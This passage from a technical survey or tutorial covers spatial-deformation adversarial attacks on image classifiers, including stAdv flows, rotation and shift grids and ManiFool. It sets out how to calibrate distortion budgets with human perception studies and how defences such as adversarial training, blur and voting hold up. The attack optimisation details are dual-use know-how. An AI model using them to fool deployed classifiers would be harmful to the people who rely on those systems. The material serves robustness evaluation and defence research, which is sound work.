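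The deformation is a spline with 32 control points along each of the three axes. This takes about 98,000 numbers for a scan of 8.4 million voxels (three-dimensional pixels), whereas a dense flow would need 25 million. The search starts from zero displacement and takes 100 steps with Adam, a common gradient-based optimiser. The loss combines a margin term with penalties on smoothness and bending energy, each with a weight of $10^8$. Such a large value is further evidence that weights are hard to compare between different loss formulas.

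The margin term has a different purpose from stAdv's. An attacker only needs to reach the decision boundary, but a surgeon has little use for a skull that the classifiers can barely assign to one sex. The search therefore continues until the logits pass the boundary by 4.5, a probability of about 99%. It uses six classifiers, each applied to the scan and its mirror image, and combines their outputs with a smooth minimum that gives the most weight to the output with the smallest margin.

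When the search used several classifiers at once, two classifiers outside the search gave every deformed test scan the intended label. When it used only one, about 71% of the scans got that label. Fooling several networks at once evidently produces changes that also work on other networks. But the two outside classifiers mislabel 14% and 11% of real skulls, so their perfect score on deformed ones suggests that the search makes skulls more typical of the target sex than many real skulls are, which a surgeon might not want.

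A penalty is a reasonable choice here because Friedrich and colleagues don't need a budget that is comparable across models. They aren't ranking classifiers, and they chose their settings by judging whether the resulting anatomy looked plausible.

### Numerical faults and their symptoms

The flow loss has no usable gradient at zero flow. Each of its terms is a square root, and the slope of a square root is infinite at zero. When two neighbouring flow vectors are equal, the chain rule multiplies this infinite slope by zero, which gives NaN ("not a number"). The next update makes the flow NaN, and every later warp is NaN as well. If a search starts from the unaltered image, its loss therefore becomes NaN after the first step.

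The stadv package adds $10^{-8}$ under the root to prevent this. As a small side effect, a zero flow on a 32-by-32 image has a flow loss of about 0.41 instead of 0. Squared penalties, like those of Friedrich and colleagues, don't have the problem.

Even with a valid gradient, the search can stop at a poor local minimum. Suppose the margin in the one-parameter example is $3-12s^2$, which falls slowly at first but still reaches the boundary at $s=0.5$. At a weight of 0.05, the total up to the boundary is $3-12s^2+s$, which has a slope of $+1$ at $s=0$. A search that starts from zero stays there, with a total of 3, although the total at the boundary is only 0.5. Any start beyond $s=1/24$ leads to the boundary. If a tester repeats a failed attack from several random flows and some of the runs succeed, the optimiser caused the first failure.

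Successful runs also end in local minima. A uniform shift has no flow loss, so if some shift, however long, makes the classifier choose the target, the total loss there is zero and no other flow can have a lower one. A perfect optimiser could therefore return a very long shift. Sun and colleagues found that flow attacks instead rearrange pixels locally, mostly where colours change sharply, whatever the weight on the flow loss. A classifier that withstands stAdv may therefore still fail on a simple shift. Sun and colleagues suggest that local changes are already enough to fool the classifier and that nothing in the search directs it towards a rotation or another movement of the whole shape, so their own attack adds a separate set of six parameters that can shift, rotate, stretch or slant the whole image.

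Interpolation can also fool the classifier by blurring the image. Along one row, for a displacement $f$ between −1 and 1 pixel, linear interpolation gives exactly

$$\hat{x}_p=x_p+\frac f2\,(x_{p+1}-x_{p-1})+\frac{|f|}2\,(x_{p+1}-2x_p+x_{p-1}).$$

The middle term describes the movement and changes sign with $f$. The last term describes the blur and is the same whichever way the pixel moves. Averaging the warp by $f$ with the warp by $-f$ therefore cancels the movement and keeps the blur. If the classifier also misclassifies this averaged image, blur alone is enough to explain the error.

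Dumont's random start is a strong example of this. Its average vector is half a pixel across and half a pixel down, and sampling at that offset returns the unweighted mean of four pixels.

Blur accumulates when each step warps the previous step's output. Two successive half-pixel shifts replace each pixel with a weighted average of three pixels, with weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, whereas a single one-pixel shift copies the values exactly. *Joint Adversarial Training* warns of this and adds up the flow across steps, so that each step applies the total flow to the original image in a single warp.

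## Testing whether people notice a deformation

Only an experiment with viewers can show whether people notice a deformation. The limits and penalties in these attacks don't involve human judgments, so a tester can keep the maximum displacement to one pixel and set the smoothness bound to 0.1 without knowing whether anyone would notice the resulting warps. The conclusions an experiment supports depend on the question viewers answer.

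### Three questions for viewers

Suppose a tester rotates a photograph of a cat by 10 degrees. People still call it a cat, so it passes a labeling test. It also passes a test of whether it looks like a real photograph, since people often hold a camera crooked. But it fails a side-by-side comparison with the original, where the difference is obvious.

| Question | What viewers do | Claim it supports |
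|---|---|---|
| Does the image keep its label? | Separate groups name the object in the original and in the altered image | A classifier that changes its answer is wrong by human standards |
| Does it look real? | Viewers rate single images, or choose the more realistic of two | A person who sees the image is unlikely to suspect tampering |
| Can viewers tell it from the original? | Viewers look for the odd one out among copies | The change is hard to see even in a direct comparison |

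Keeping the label and looking real are independent. A street scene with a wavy lamp post keeps its label but looks wrong, while a handwritten 1 smoothly bent into a 7 looks like ordinary handwriting but has lost its label. An image that viewers can't tell from the original passes all three tests. Realism matters mainly when a person might inspect the image before or after the classifier does.

### The stAdv study

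Xiao and colleagues tested how realistic their warped images looked by warping 600 photographs from an ImageNet-compatible set and recruiting 93 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. In each trial, a person saw an original and its warp side by side for two seconds, then had unlimited time to choose the more realistic one. Each person could do at most 50 trials, and about five people judged each pair. Viewers who saw no difference would choose the warp half the time. Participants chose it in 47.01% ± 1.96% of the 2,740 trials, and Xiao and colleagues conclude that the warps are almost indistinguishable from natural images.

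"Almost" is the right word. If the choices were independent, the 95% half-width would be

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.4701\times0.5299}{2740}}\approx0.019,$$

or about 1.9 percentage points. The interval runs from 45.1% to 48.9% and excludes 50%, so viewers did somewhat better than guessing. The choices weren't fully independent, because each person judged many pairs and each pair had several judges. To reach 50%, the interval would have to be 1.6 times as wide, as it would be if the 2,740 choices carried only as much information as 1,070 independent ones.

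The effect is small, however. If viewers recognise the warp in a share $d$ of the trials and guess in the rest, they choose it in $(1-d)/2$ of all trials, which puts $d$ at about 6%. That average could mean that every warp is very slightly noticeable, or that 36 of the 600 are obvious and the others invisible. The estimate also assumes that everyone was paying attention, but the paper describes no attention checks. If half the choices were random clicks, the attentive viewers would have recognised the warp in about 12% of their trials.

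The study doesn't establish a budget for flow size, because each photograph had only one warp, of whatever size the attack produced. If the warps came from the appendix's search over weights, they may have been close to the smallest that would fool an undefended network, and a defended network might require larger ones. Nobody labelled the images. There were also no digits or CIFAR-10 thumbnails, although Xiao and colleagues cite the study as evidence of image quality when they attack defended classifiers on those datasets.

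The study also included no other attack, although a 2018 survey describes it as a comparison of stAdv with FGSM and C&W. The paper only shows examples from the three attacks side by side, and the claim that stAdv's look more realistic is the researchers' own impression.

### Rating one image at a time

An attacker's target rarely has the original image to compare with. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) provides a protocol and software for testing people in that situation. Participants rate images one at a time on a five-point scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Each person rates 50 unaltered photographs and 50 altered ones, drawn at random, so they might never see both versions of the same picture.

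The protocol's extra work is mostly screening. Participants must read five colour-blindness plates without a mistake, then pick the modified image in at least five of six practice pairs. Six attention checks are mixed in with the rated images. Three are grossly corrupted photographs, and three contain a written instruction to choose a particular answer. Anyone who fails two of the six is excluded. In the first experiment, only 74 of the 128 people invited got through all the screening. If the Mechanical Turk participants in the stAdv study were similar, many of their choices may have been close to random, which would pull the result towards 50%.

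The statistics also differ from the usual kind. An ordinary significance test asks whether two averages differ, and a small or careless study can easily fail to find a difference that exists. Fazlija and colleagues therefore use an equivalence test, which requires positive evidence that the difference is smaller than a margin. With $\mu_{\text{real}}$ and $\mu_{\text{mod}}$ for the average ratings, an attack passes if the data reject both

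$$\mu_{\text{real}}-\mu_{\text{mod}}<-0.2\quad\text{and}\quad\mu_{\text{real}}-\mu_{\text{mod}}>0.2 .$$

The margin of 0.2 is based on how much the average for real photographs varied in simulations with smaller samples of participants. In the same simulations, 50 participants per attack appeared to be enough.

If the choices were independent, the 90% interval for the stAdv figures would run from 45.4% to 48.6%. On this test, stAdv would then pass as practically equivalent to real photographs with a margin of 5 points around 50%, but fail with a margin of 3 points. Researchers therefore have to set the margin before seeing the data, because otherwise they could choose it to get either result.

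SCOOTER's 346 participants rated six attacks on an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Three of the attacks change colours, and three use diffusion models, a type of image generator.

| Attack | Type | Classifier fooled | Mean rating, altered | Mean rating, real | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | Colour | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | Colour | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | Colour | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
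| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | Diffusion | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

All six attacks clearly fail the test, although earlier work had presented such attacks as imperceptible. AdvPP comes closest, but its gap is more than five times the allowed margin. It fooled the classifier on only 8% of the photographs, and participants rated only the successes, so the images they saw may come from photographs that needed little alteration. For Natural Color Fool, participants rated results from nearly all the photographs.

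Asking viewers how real an image looks doesn't test whether the attack has replaced the original picture. Fazlija and colleagues describe ACA's outputs as new images that only vaguely resemble the originals, yet viewers found them more real than the outputs of four other attacks, measured by the gap.

The experiments included no warp attack, so they provide no direct evidence about stAdv. The protocol could be used to test a warp attack with some changes. Its practice pairs show recoloured, filtered and noisy images, which would train people to look for the wrong kind of change, and colour blindness would matter less than eyesight. A full study costs about £215. Fazlija and colleagues also tried GPT-4o as a cheap substitute for people. It gave a negative rating to at least 87% of the images from four attacks but to only 29% of AdvPP's, which are also the hardest for people to detect.

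### What viewers know in advance

People are presumably more likely to notice alterations when told to look for them. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave participants that instruction in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, to check their pixel attack on models that answer questions about images. Participants labelled 25 altered and 25 clean images, shown in random order.

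| $L_\infty$ budget | Altered images identified | Clean images identified |
|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 42% | 98% |
| 8/255 | 27.4% | 93.1% |

Zhao and colleagues take the first row to mean that 58% of their images pass a human check even when viewers know to look for alterations. But these viewers were very reluctant to call an image altered. At the larger budget, they called about 11 of the 50 images altered, when 25 were.

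Signal detection theory separates the ability to see a difference from the willingness to report one. Its standard measure is

$$d'=z(\text{hit rate})-z(\text{false-alarm rate}),$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A hit is an altered image that the viewer calls altered, and a false alarm is a clean one. The figures give a $d'$ of 1.85 at the larger budget and 0.88 at the smaller. Under the theory's usual assumptions, viewers with this sensitivity who had to choose the altered image from a pair would be right about 90% and 73% of the time. An attack that 58% of the time "passes" one test could therefore fail another badly, with the same images and the same eyes.

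The study can't show how much the warning affected the results, because every participant received it. Measuring that would take two randomly assigned groups who see the same images, one with the warning and one without. In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues told participants that exactly half of 40 images were altered and required them to pick 20, but all 40 were altered. The average selection rate was therefore bound to be 50%, so the rates of 84% for one attack and about 30% for another rank the attacks but don't measure how visible any of them is.

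### Sensitivity to warps in natural scenes

Vision scientists measured how well people see warps before stAdv existed, and their experiments varied the warp's size, which the stAdv study did not. In *(In) Sensitivity to spatial distortion in natural scenes*, Bex (2010) applied periodic distortions to one quadrant of a greyscale photograph and asked viewers to identify the quadrant. Jennings, Wang and colleagues, summarising this work in *Detection of chromatic and luminance distortions in natural scenes*, write that sensitivity depended on the distortion's spatial frequency and distance from the centre of gaze, and on the scene's contrast and structure. People were best at seeing distortions in regions that contained edges, though crowding many edges together makes the task harder.

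Jennings and colleagues also summarise a 2007 experiment by Kingdom, Field and Olmos that compared image alterations with the same Euclidean pixel distance. Viewers were relatively insensitive to shifts of the image and relatively sensitive to added noise, so an $L_2$ budget just small enough to hide noise is stricter than necessary for shifts.

In their own experiments, Jennings and colleagues rippled photographs with a sine wave, horizontally and vertically at once. Viewers saw two images in turn, each for a fifth of a second, and chose the distorted one. Along one axis, the flow is

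$$f(u)=A\sin\frac{2\pi u}{\lambda},$$

where $A$ is the largest displacement and $\lambda$ the length of one ripple, both in pixels. The displacements of neighbouring pixels then differ by at most about $2\pi A/\lambda$.

The amplitude $A$ at which viewers noticed a ripple grew almost exactly in proportion to its wavelength $\lambda$. On logarithmic axes, the slope of threshold amplitude against frequency was −0.97 for real photographs, where −1 would be exact proportion. The ratio $A/\lambda$ at threshold was therefore nearly constant, and Jennings and colleagues conclude that detection is limited mainly by how quickly the distortion changes across the image. In a flow field, the smoothness bound $\gamma$ limits that rate of change.

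Suppose, for illustration, that people start to notice ripples at $\gamma=0.05$. A ripple 24 pixels long would become visible at an amplitude of 0.19 pixels, and one 240 pixels long at 1.9 pixels. A limit of $\delta\le1$ alone would allow short ripples that are clearly visible and exclude long ones that people don't notice. This evidence from people, rather than from the mathematics of filters, is the best so far for including $\gamma$ in a budget.

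Only five people took part in this experiment, two of them authors. The shortest ripple was about 24 pixels long at their viewing distance, so the result doesn't cover flows that vary from one pixel to the next, as stAdv's apparently do on large photographs.

Viewers did equally well whether the undistorted image showed the same scene or a different one. Jennings and colleagues infer that people have a built-in sense of how a normal scene looks. The study had five observers, so finding no difference is weak evidence that none exists. But if the inference holds, withholding the original won't do much to hide a ripple. It would still hide a uniform shift, because the shifted scene looks normal.

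The researchers also distorted colour and brightness separately. When an image contained only one of the two, the distortion had to be larger for people to notice it in colour than in brightness. This supports the idea behind the Chroma-Shift attack, which moves only colour, but only two observers took part in the comparison.

*The visibility of Eidolon distortions in things and stuff* (Mahncke, Eicke-Kanani and colleagues, 2025) used random displacement fields, which are closer than neat ripples to the irregular flows that real attacks produce. The reach setting controls how strong the distortion is, and the grain setting controls how coarse it is. Viewers looked at a fixed point while three versions of an image appeared in turn, 6.4 degrees to the right of that point. Either one or two of them were distorted, and viewers picked the odd one out. The researchers analysed data from 26 people.

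The researchers switched to this task after a pilot in which participants had to say which of two images was distorted. Participants reported that they could sometimes see a difference without knowing which image was the original. The same thing could have happened in the stAdv study, where viewers who saw the difference but found both versions plausible would have had to guess. A result near 50% in that study is therefore not evidence that the warps were invisible.

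Mahncke and colleagues found that the reach people needed to detect a distortion increased with each step from the finest grain to the coarsest. This agrees with the ripple experiment, since a coarse field of the same strength changes more slowly across the image. Mean squared pixel error didn't depend on grain, so it didn't capture a property that affected what people saw. The researchers expect the trend to reverse for extremely fine grain, where the eye can no longer resolve the distortion. A fixed $\gamma$ would then be too strict at the finest scale.

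Distortions were also harder to see in pictures of textures and materials than in scenes with clear object boundaries, at every grain. The difference in threshold was plausibly between 0.3 and 2.7 units of reach, depending on the grain, and the main tests used reaches from 1 to 8. *Image content is more important than Bouma's Law for scene metamers* reports a similar effect with patches of synthetic texture instead of warps. Whether people noticed a patch depended on what that part of the photograph showed.

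### What this means for one flow budget

A single value of $\delta$ can't match human sensitivity, because the displacement that people notice grows with the scale of the warp. A single value of $\gamma$ does better across scales, and $\gamma$ stays the same when someone enlarges the picture or sits closer to the screen. But no single value of $\gamma$ fits a brick wall and a portrait equally well. If a tester sets $\gamma$ from the average picture, the limit will allow visible warps in scenes with clean outlines and rule out invisible ones in gravel or foliage.

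Adversarial flows concentrate on the edges of objects, where people are most sensitive, while a random field or a ripple spreads over the whole image. A threshold from random warps may therefore be too high for an attack with the same $\gamma$. Thresholds from images that viewers saw in their peripheral vision, as in the experiment by Mahncke and colleagues, are also likely to be too high for a picture viewed directly.

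All of these thresholds concern detection or apparent distortion, so a budget that only has to protect the label could be much larger.

### Human judgments inside the search

An attack could use people's judgments while it runs, instead of relying on measurements of their sensitivity made beforehand. Viewers would judge each warp the search produces, and their answers would replace the flow loss. The attack would then not need a formula that matches perception, and viewers would notice artefacts that the formula doesn't measure.

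Testing with people requires many judgments. Collecting 50 for each of the 73 evaluations in the stadv demonstration would take 3,650 judgments for a single digit, more than in the whole stAdv study. People's answers also provide no gradient, because they show that a warp is visible but not which of its thousands of vectors to change. Small samples make the answers noisy as well.

Letting people choose among a few finished candidates takes less work. For example, a tester could run stAdv with five flow-loss weights, discard the warps that fail to fool the classifier, and ask viewers which of the rest looks least altered. The result depends on those viewers and that image, so this method helps to find a convincing adversarial example but doesn't set the same distortion limit for two classifiers. To compare classifiers, testers have to collect the judgments before the search and use them to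 set one limit for all the classifiers.

### Setting a budget from human data

Setting a distortion budget requires a question to ask people, a tolerance, and a measured curve that relates the flow to their answers. The procedure below uses the strictest question, whether people can tell the warped image from the original.

1. Write down the tolerance before collecting data, such as "attentive viewers detect at most 10% of the warps". Also fix the image size, the viewing distance or display size, and the exposure time, since the result will hold only for those.
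2. Draw photographs from the actual test set and sort them by content, for example into scenes with clear outlines and pictures that are mostly texture.
3. Choose four or five values of $\gamma$ and a fixed $\delta$. At each value, make one set of warps by running the attack within that budget and another from random smooth flows. The attack's warps set the budget, and the random ones show whether it has found something people see unusually well.
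4. Show three images at a time, two the same and one different, and ask for the odd one out. Include some blatant warps as attention checks, and decide in advance how many misses exclude a participant.
5. Convert the share of correct answers $P$ into a detection rate. Guessing is right a third of the time, so $P=\tfrac13+\tfrac23d$ and $d=(3P-1)/2$.
6. Take the largest $\gamma$ at which the upper confidence limit on $d$ stays within the tolerance, provided that every smaller value passes too. Do this separately for each type of picture, and use the lowest of the results if the test needs a single budget.
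7. Confirm the chosen value with new pictures and new people, because picking the best of several noisy results tends to flatter it.

The table illustrates step 6 with invented data, using 600 judgments at each level and a tolerance of 10%. The one-sided 95% limits assume that the judgments are independent.

| $\gamma$ | Correct answers | Estimated detection rate | Upper limit | Within tolerance? |
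|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 34% | 1.0% | 5.8% | Yes |
| 0.05 | 36% | 4.0% | 8.8% | Yes |
| 0.10 | 45% | 17.5% | 22.5% | No |
| 0.20 | 70% | 55.0% | 59.6% | No |

The budget here would be $\gamma=0.05$. With 150 judgments per level, the upper limit at 0.05 would be about 13.7%, and the same percentages would no longer support that budget. Four levels of 600 judgments come to 2,400 trials, or 48 people at 50 trials each, for one type of picture and one kind of warp. A real analysis should use a mixed-effects model, like the one in SCOOTER, to account for repeated judgments by the same person and of the same picture. This will usually widen the limits.

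The average detection rate can also hide a few obvious failures. Viewers might detect 5% of warps overall because they always spot the same 5% of pictures. The tester should then look at those pictures and either lower the budget for that type of picture or report them separately.

If the budget only has to preserve the label, steps 4 to 6 change. Separate groups of people name the object in the original and in the warp, as in the studies by Sharif and colleagues, and the tester checks that accuracy drops by no more than a preset margin on the warps. This version also suits $\delta$, because people who compare two pictures will spot a three-pixel shift, but hardly anyone will relabel the object. An odd-one-out test would therefore exclude shifts that a classifier ought to handle.

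Researchers need to repeat the measurements when the classifier changes substantially. Fazlija and colleagues suspect that attacks had to alter images more conspicuously to fool their robust ResNet-50 than to fool earlier, weaker targets. An attack on a stronger model may likewise bend the outlines that people rely on, even at the same $\gamma$, so viewers who missed the old warps could notice the new ones.

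## Testing and training a classifier against deformations

Once a tester has a budget, the easiest deformations to try are those that move the whole image together. A rotation and a shift take only three numbers, so a program can try several hundred combinations per image and check whether any changes the predicted label. A flow field has far too many numbers to search this way, so it needs a gradient search.

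### Trying every rotation and shift

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, ran this test on standard classifiers for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction and shifts of up to roughly 10% of the image's width along each axis (3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10, 24 for ImageNet). Their grid combines 31 angles with 5 horizontal and 5 vertical shifts, for a total of 775 transformations. A classifier gets credit for an image only if it labels all 775 versions correctly.

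These changes are easy to see. A 30-degree rotation of a 32-by-32 image moves the corner pixels by 11.3 pixels and needs a smoothness bound of 0.5. The test therefore assumes only that people would still give the image the same label. That seems safe for most photographs, although no viewers were asked to confirm it.

| Search | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered images) | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
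| One random transformation | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Gradient search, 200 steps | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of 10 random transformations | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Full grid | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

The percentages are the classifiers' accuracy. On CIFAR-10, even a single random transformation lowers accuracy by more than 30 percentage points, so a slightly crooked camera could cause many of these errors without an attacker.

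Ten random tries find about 80% of the failures that the grid finds on CIFAR-10, but only about a third on MNIST. The number of tries needed depends on what fraction of transformations fool the classifier on a given image. Ten tries will find at least one such transformation 89% of the time if a fifth of them fool it, but less than 10% of the time if only one in a hundred does. Random tries and the grid both need only the classifier's output, so a tester can run them on a system whose internals are secret.

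Rotating an image pushes its corners out of the frame and leaves gaps, which Engstrom and colleagues filled with black. To test whether the missing content caused the errors, they trained new networks on images placed on a larger black canvas, so that nothing left the frame. Cropping doesn't explain the failures, because accuracy under the grid was still only 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet, where it was lower than without the canvas.

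The fill does affect the score, however. One CIFAR-10 network trained on randomly transformed images with black gaps scored 59.9% under the grid when the gaps were black and 40.6% when a mirror image of the picture filled them. Alternating between the two fills during training gave 57.0% with black gaps and 52.6% with mirrored ones.

### Why the gradient search failed

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 200 gradient steps reduced accuracy no more than one random transformation did. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift and found many low peaks, where a search that only climbs gets stuck. On MNIST they also found large flat areas with no slope to follow. This search can adjust only three values, the angle and two shifts, whereas a pixel attack can adjust thousands and probably has some direction left that raises the loss.

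The search may also just have been weak. Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017), in *Geometric robustness of deep networks*, got much better results from gradients with their method ManiFool, which looks for the smallest transformation that changes the label. At each step, it computes which small rotation, shift or rescaling reduces the original label's lead fastest, picks the step length that reduces it most, and adds part of the previous step to get past small bumps. It measures the result by adding up the $L_2$ changes along the path from the original to the transformed image and dividing by the $L_2$ norm of the original.

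Kanbak and colleagues compared ManiFool with Manitest, an exhaustive search, on 1,000 MNIST digits. For rotations and shifts together, the average distance to a fooling transformation was 1.40 with ManiFool and 1.33 with Manitest. ManiFool took 3.6 seconds per image, compared with 23.9 for Manitest. Across four families of transformations, ManiFool overestimated the distance by a small margin, 1% to 9%, but the comparison covers only digits and a small network. The distance is also harder to interpret than an angle, because the same rotation has a longer path, and therefore a larger distance, in a more detailed picture.

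For rotations and shifts, grid search remains the safer choice. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) confirms that it finds the most damaging rotations and shifts. In some of its experiments, a finer grid of 7,500 transformations lowered accuracy only slightly more than a coarser one.

A grid search isn't feasible for flow fields, because even five values for each of the 2,048 numbers in a 32-by-32 flow would give far more combinations than any computer could try. Gradients work well instead. In *Joint Adversarial Training*, 20 steps with displacements of up to 0.3 pixels reduced the accuracy of an undefended CIFAR-10 network from 95.6% to 0.1%. Sun and colleagues plotted the loss for a search over flows and whole-image movements together, and found it much smoother than the loss for rotations and shifts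 alone. But a smooth plot doesn't prove that the search finds the worst rotation, so a tester still needs to run the grid search too.

### Training on transformed images, and voting

The obvious remedy, randomly rotating and shifting the training images, barely helped on ImageNet and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 10 points. Engstrom and colleagues did better by drawing ten random transformations of each training image and training on the one with the highest loss. This is an approximate form of adversarial training and makes training about six times slower.

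They also tried voting, in which the classifier labels several copies of the incoming image, each randomly shifted by up to 5% of its width and randomly rotated by up to 15 degrees, and outputs the most common label.

| Training | CIFAR-10: unaltered | CIFAR-10: grid | ImageNet: unaltered | ImageNet: grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.6% | 2.8% | 76.0% | 31.4% |
| Random transformations | 90.0% | 58.9% | 66.0% | 32.9% |
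| Worst of 10 | 91.3% | 69.2% | 76.1% | 52.8% |
| Worst of 10, plus voting | 93.4% | 77.3% | 74.9% | 56.5% |

Training on a wider range than the test allows, up to 40 degrees and 4 pixels, raised the last CIFAR-10 figure to 81.5%. Voting alone gave mixed results. On the standard MNIST network it lowered accuracy under the grid from 26.0% to 18.8%, and on the standard CIFAR-10 network it lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 12 points. Voting among copies helps only if the network classifies most of them correctly.

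ManiFool can also supply training images. Kanbak and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network for one extra pass over images that ManiFool had transformed, and the average size of the smallest transformation that fooled the network rose from 1.13 to 1.78. An extra pass over randomly transformed images, with transformations of similar size, raised it to 1.55, and after an extra pass over ordinary images it was 1.10. After five passes, the network had lost 0.6% of its accuracy on unaltered images.

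### stAdv against networks trained on pixel changes

In 2018, most defences trained only on pixel changes. Xiao and colleagues tested stAdv against three such defences: adversarial training with FGSM, adversarial training with PGD, and ensemble adversarial training, which uses attack images made for other networks. The table gives the range of stAdv's success rates across the three defences.

| Network | FGSM | C&W | stAdv |
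|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, model A | 1.6–4.4% | 3.0–4.6% | 32.6–48.4% |
| MNIST, model B | 2.7–9.0% | 3.0–4.5% | 46.1–50.2% |
| MNIST, model C | 1.5–3.2% | 0.9–1.0% | 28.1–30.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 10.0–22.8% | 10.3–21.4% | 36.9–49.2% |
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet-34 | 4.7–14.9% | 7.6–13.9% | 29.6–31.7% |

Xiao and colleagues write that the defences keep the success rates of FGSM and C&W below 10%, which is true on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10. stAdv still succeeds more often than both pixel attacks in every row of the table, often by a factor of ten or more on MNIST.

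However, this comparison isn't like for like. The pixel attacks had a fixed $L_\infty$ limit, 0.3 on MNIST and 8 brightness steps out of 255 on CIFAR-10, and the networks were trained against attacks with those same limits. stAdv had only a penalty on uneven movement, so it could change pixels by more than those limits, and the table doesn't show how far beyond them it had to go. A C&W attack without a limit would also have fooled more of these networks.

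stAdv's failures are hard to interpret as well. The flow-loss weight was 0.05 throughout, which may have been too high for some of the defended networks. The paper's wording also leaves it unclear whether the attack ran against the defended networks themselves or whether images made for undefended networks were simply tried on them. If they came from undefended networks, a direct attack would probably do better.

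### The blur defence

Xiao and colleagues also tested a defence that needs no training. It replaces each pixel with the average of the 3-by-3 block around it before classification, to try to smooth the attack away. On stAdv images, this restored accuracy to between 59% and 80% on MNIST, and to 45% and 50% on the two CIFAR-10 networks. For comparison, they give about 70% for FGSM images and cite Carlini and Wagner's figure of about 80% for C&W images.

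They then assumed the attacker knows about the blur. Averaging is differentiable, so they added it as the network's first layer and ran stAdv on the combined network. The attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time. The earlier figures apply only to an attacker who doesn't know the defence exists, so they are almost no evidence about security.

An adaptive attack takes the defence into account. It can be used against resizing, compression and any other preprocessing, though some steps need a differentiable substitute. Random steps such as the vote need gradients averaged over many draws. A tester should run the vote several times on each attacked image, because the outcome can change.

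### What pixel training does and doesn't protect against

Adversarial training on pixel perturbations should protect a network against some small flows but not all. At a sharp black-to-white edge, a flow of 0.3 pixels can change a pixel's value by 0.3 on a 0-to-1 scale, nearly ten times a training budget of 8/255. Where brightness changes by less than about 0.1 per pixel, the same flow stays within that budget.

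*Joint Adversarial Training* supports this using an attack with a hard limit on the flow. With flows of up to 0.3 pixels, an undefended CIFAR-10 network had 0.1% accuracy and a PGD-trained one had 45.6%, about the same as its 44.9% under the pixel attack it had trained for. So pixel training helped a great deal against these small flows, a benefit that can't be seen from stAdv's success rates.

Sun and colleagues found on three datasets that networks trained with more PGD steps resisted flow attacks better, but resisted shifts, rotations and similar whole-image movements worse. They explain this with saliency maps, which show how sensitive the classifier's output is to each pixel. Networks trained on pixel changes or flows were sensitive mainly to the outlines of objects, while those trained on rotations and shifts were sensitive to more of the picture. The maps fit the explanation but don't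 prove that this difference in sensitivity causes the trade-off.

Sun and colleagues used a gradient search for the whole-image movements, which gives reason to doubt the trade-off on CIFAR-10. Engstrom and colleagues tested a similar pair of networks, one standard and one pixel-trained, with both a gradient search and a grid search. The pixel-trained network was much less accurate than the standard one under gradient search (33.2% against 62.7%) but slightly more accurate under grid search (6.0% against 2.8%). Gradient search may work better on a pixel-trained network, which would make pixel training look harmful even when both networks are about equally vulnerable. On MNIST, however, the pixel-trained network did much worse even under grid search, with 1.2% accuracy against 26.0% for the standard one.

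### Training on pixel changes and flows together

An attacker can also warp an image and then change its pixel values. Engstrom and colleagues found that combining rotations and shifts with pixel changes lowers accuracy by roughly the sum of the losses each causes alone, which testing the attacks separately doesn't reveal.

*Joint Adversarial Training* trains on images that combine a flow deformation with pixel changes. In each step, its attack updates the flow, warps the original image again, and then updates the pixel changes. Training with a complete flow attack followed by a complete pixel attack reduced accuracy under the combined attack from 53.1% to 31.8%.

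The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, with test budgets of 8/255 for pixel changes and 0.3 pixels for flows. "One step" and "several steps" refer to the attack used in training. The test attacks took 20 steps.

| Trained on | Unaltered | Pixel attack | Flow attack | Combined attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 95.6% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Pixel changes, several steps | 85.7% | 44.9% | 45.6% | 11.6% |
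| Flows, several steps | 91.0% | 18.7% | 70.8% | 13.4% |
| Both, several steps | 76.4% | 50.4% | 60.2% | 29.6% |
| Pixel changes, one step | 91.1% | 58.4% | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| Both, one step | 92.1% | 64.0% | 68.0% | 53.1% |

With several steps, adding flows to pixel training raised accuracy under the combined attack by 18 points but lowered it by 9 points on unaltered images. The network trained on both was also less robust to flows than one trained on flows alone.

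One-step training seems to avoid this drawback, but its scores are less trustworthy. When the pixel attack took 100 steps instead of 20, the last network's accuracy fell from 64.0% to 52.7%, so the 20-step score isn't a reliable measure of robustness. The published flow and combined scores are for attacks of at most 20 steps, so they could also fall under longer attacks. A network trained with smaller budgets, 2/255 and 0.1 pixels, held up better, dropping only from 68.7% to 67.5%.

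On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, one-step joint training reached 26.6% under the combined attack, compared with 4.8% for PGD training. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, joint training reached 38.8% and PGD training 19.7%. The same caution applies to both results.

Sun and colleagues add whole-image movements and ask how much weight each kind of attack should have in training. Let $L_0$ be the loss on unaltered images (not the pixel norm of the same name), and $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_3$ the losses under pixel, flow and whole-image attacks. Their Pareto adversarial training recomputes the weights $\alpha_i$ at every step by solving

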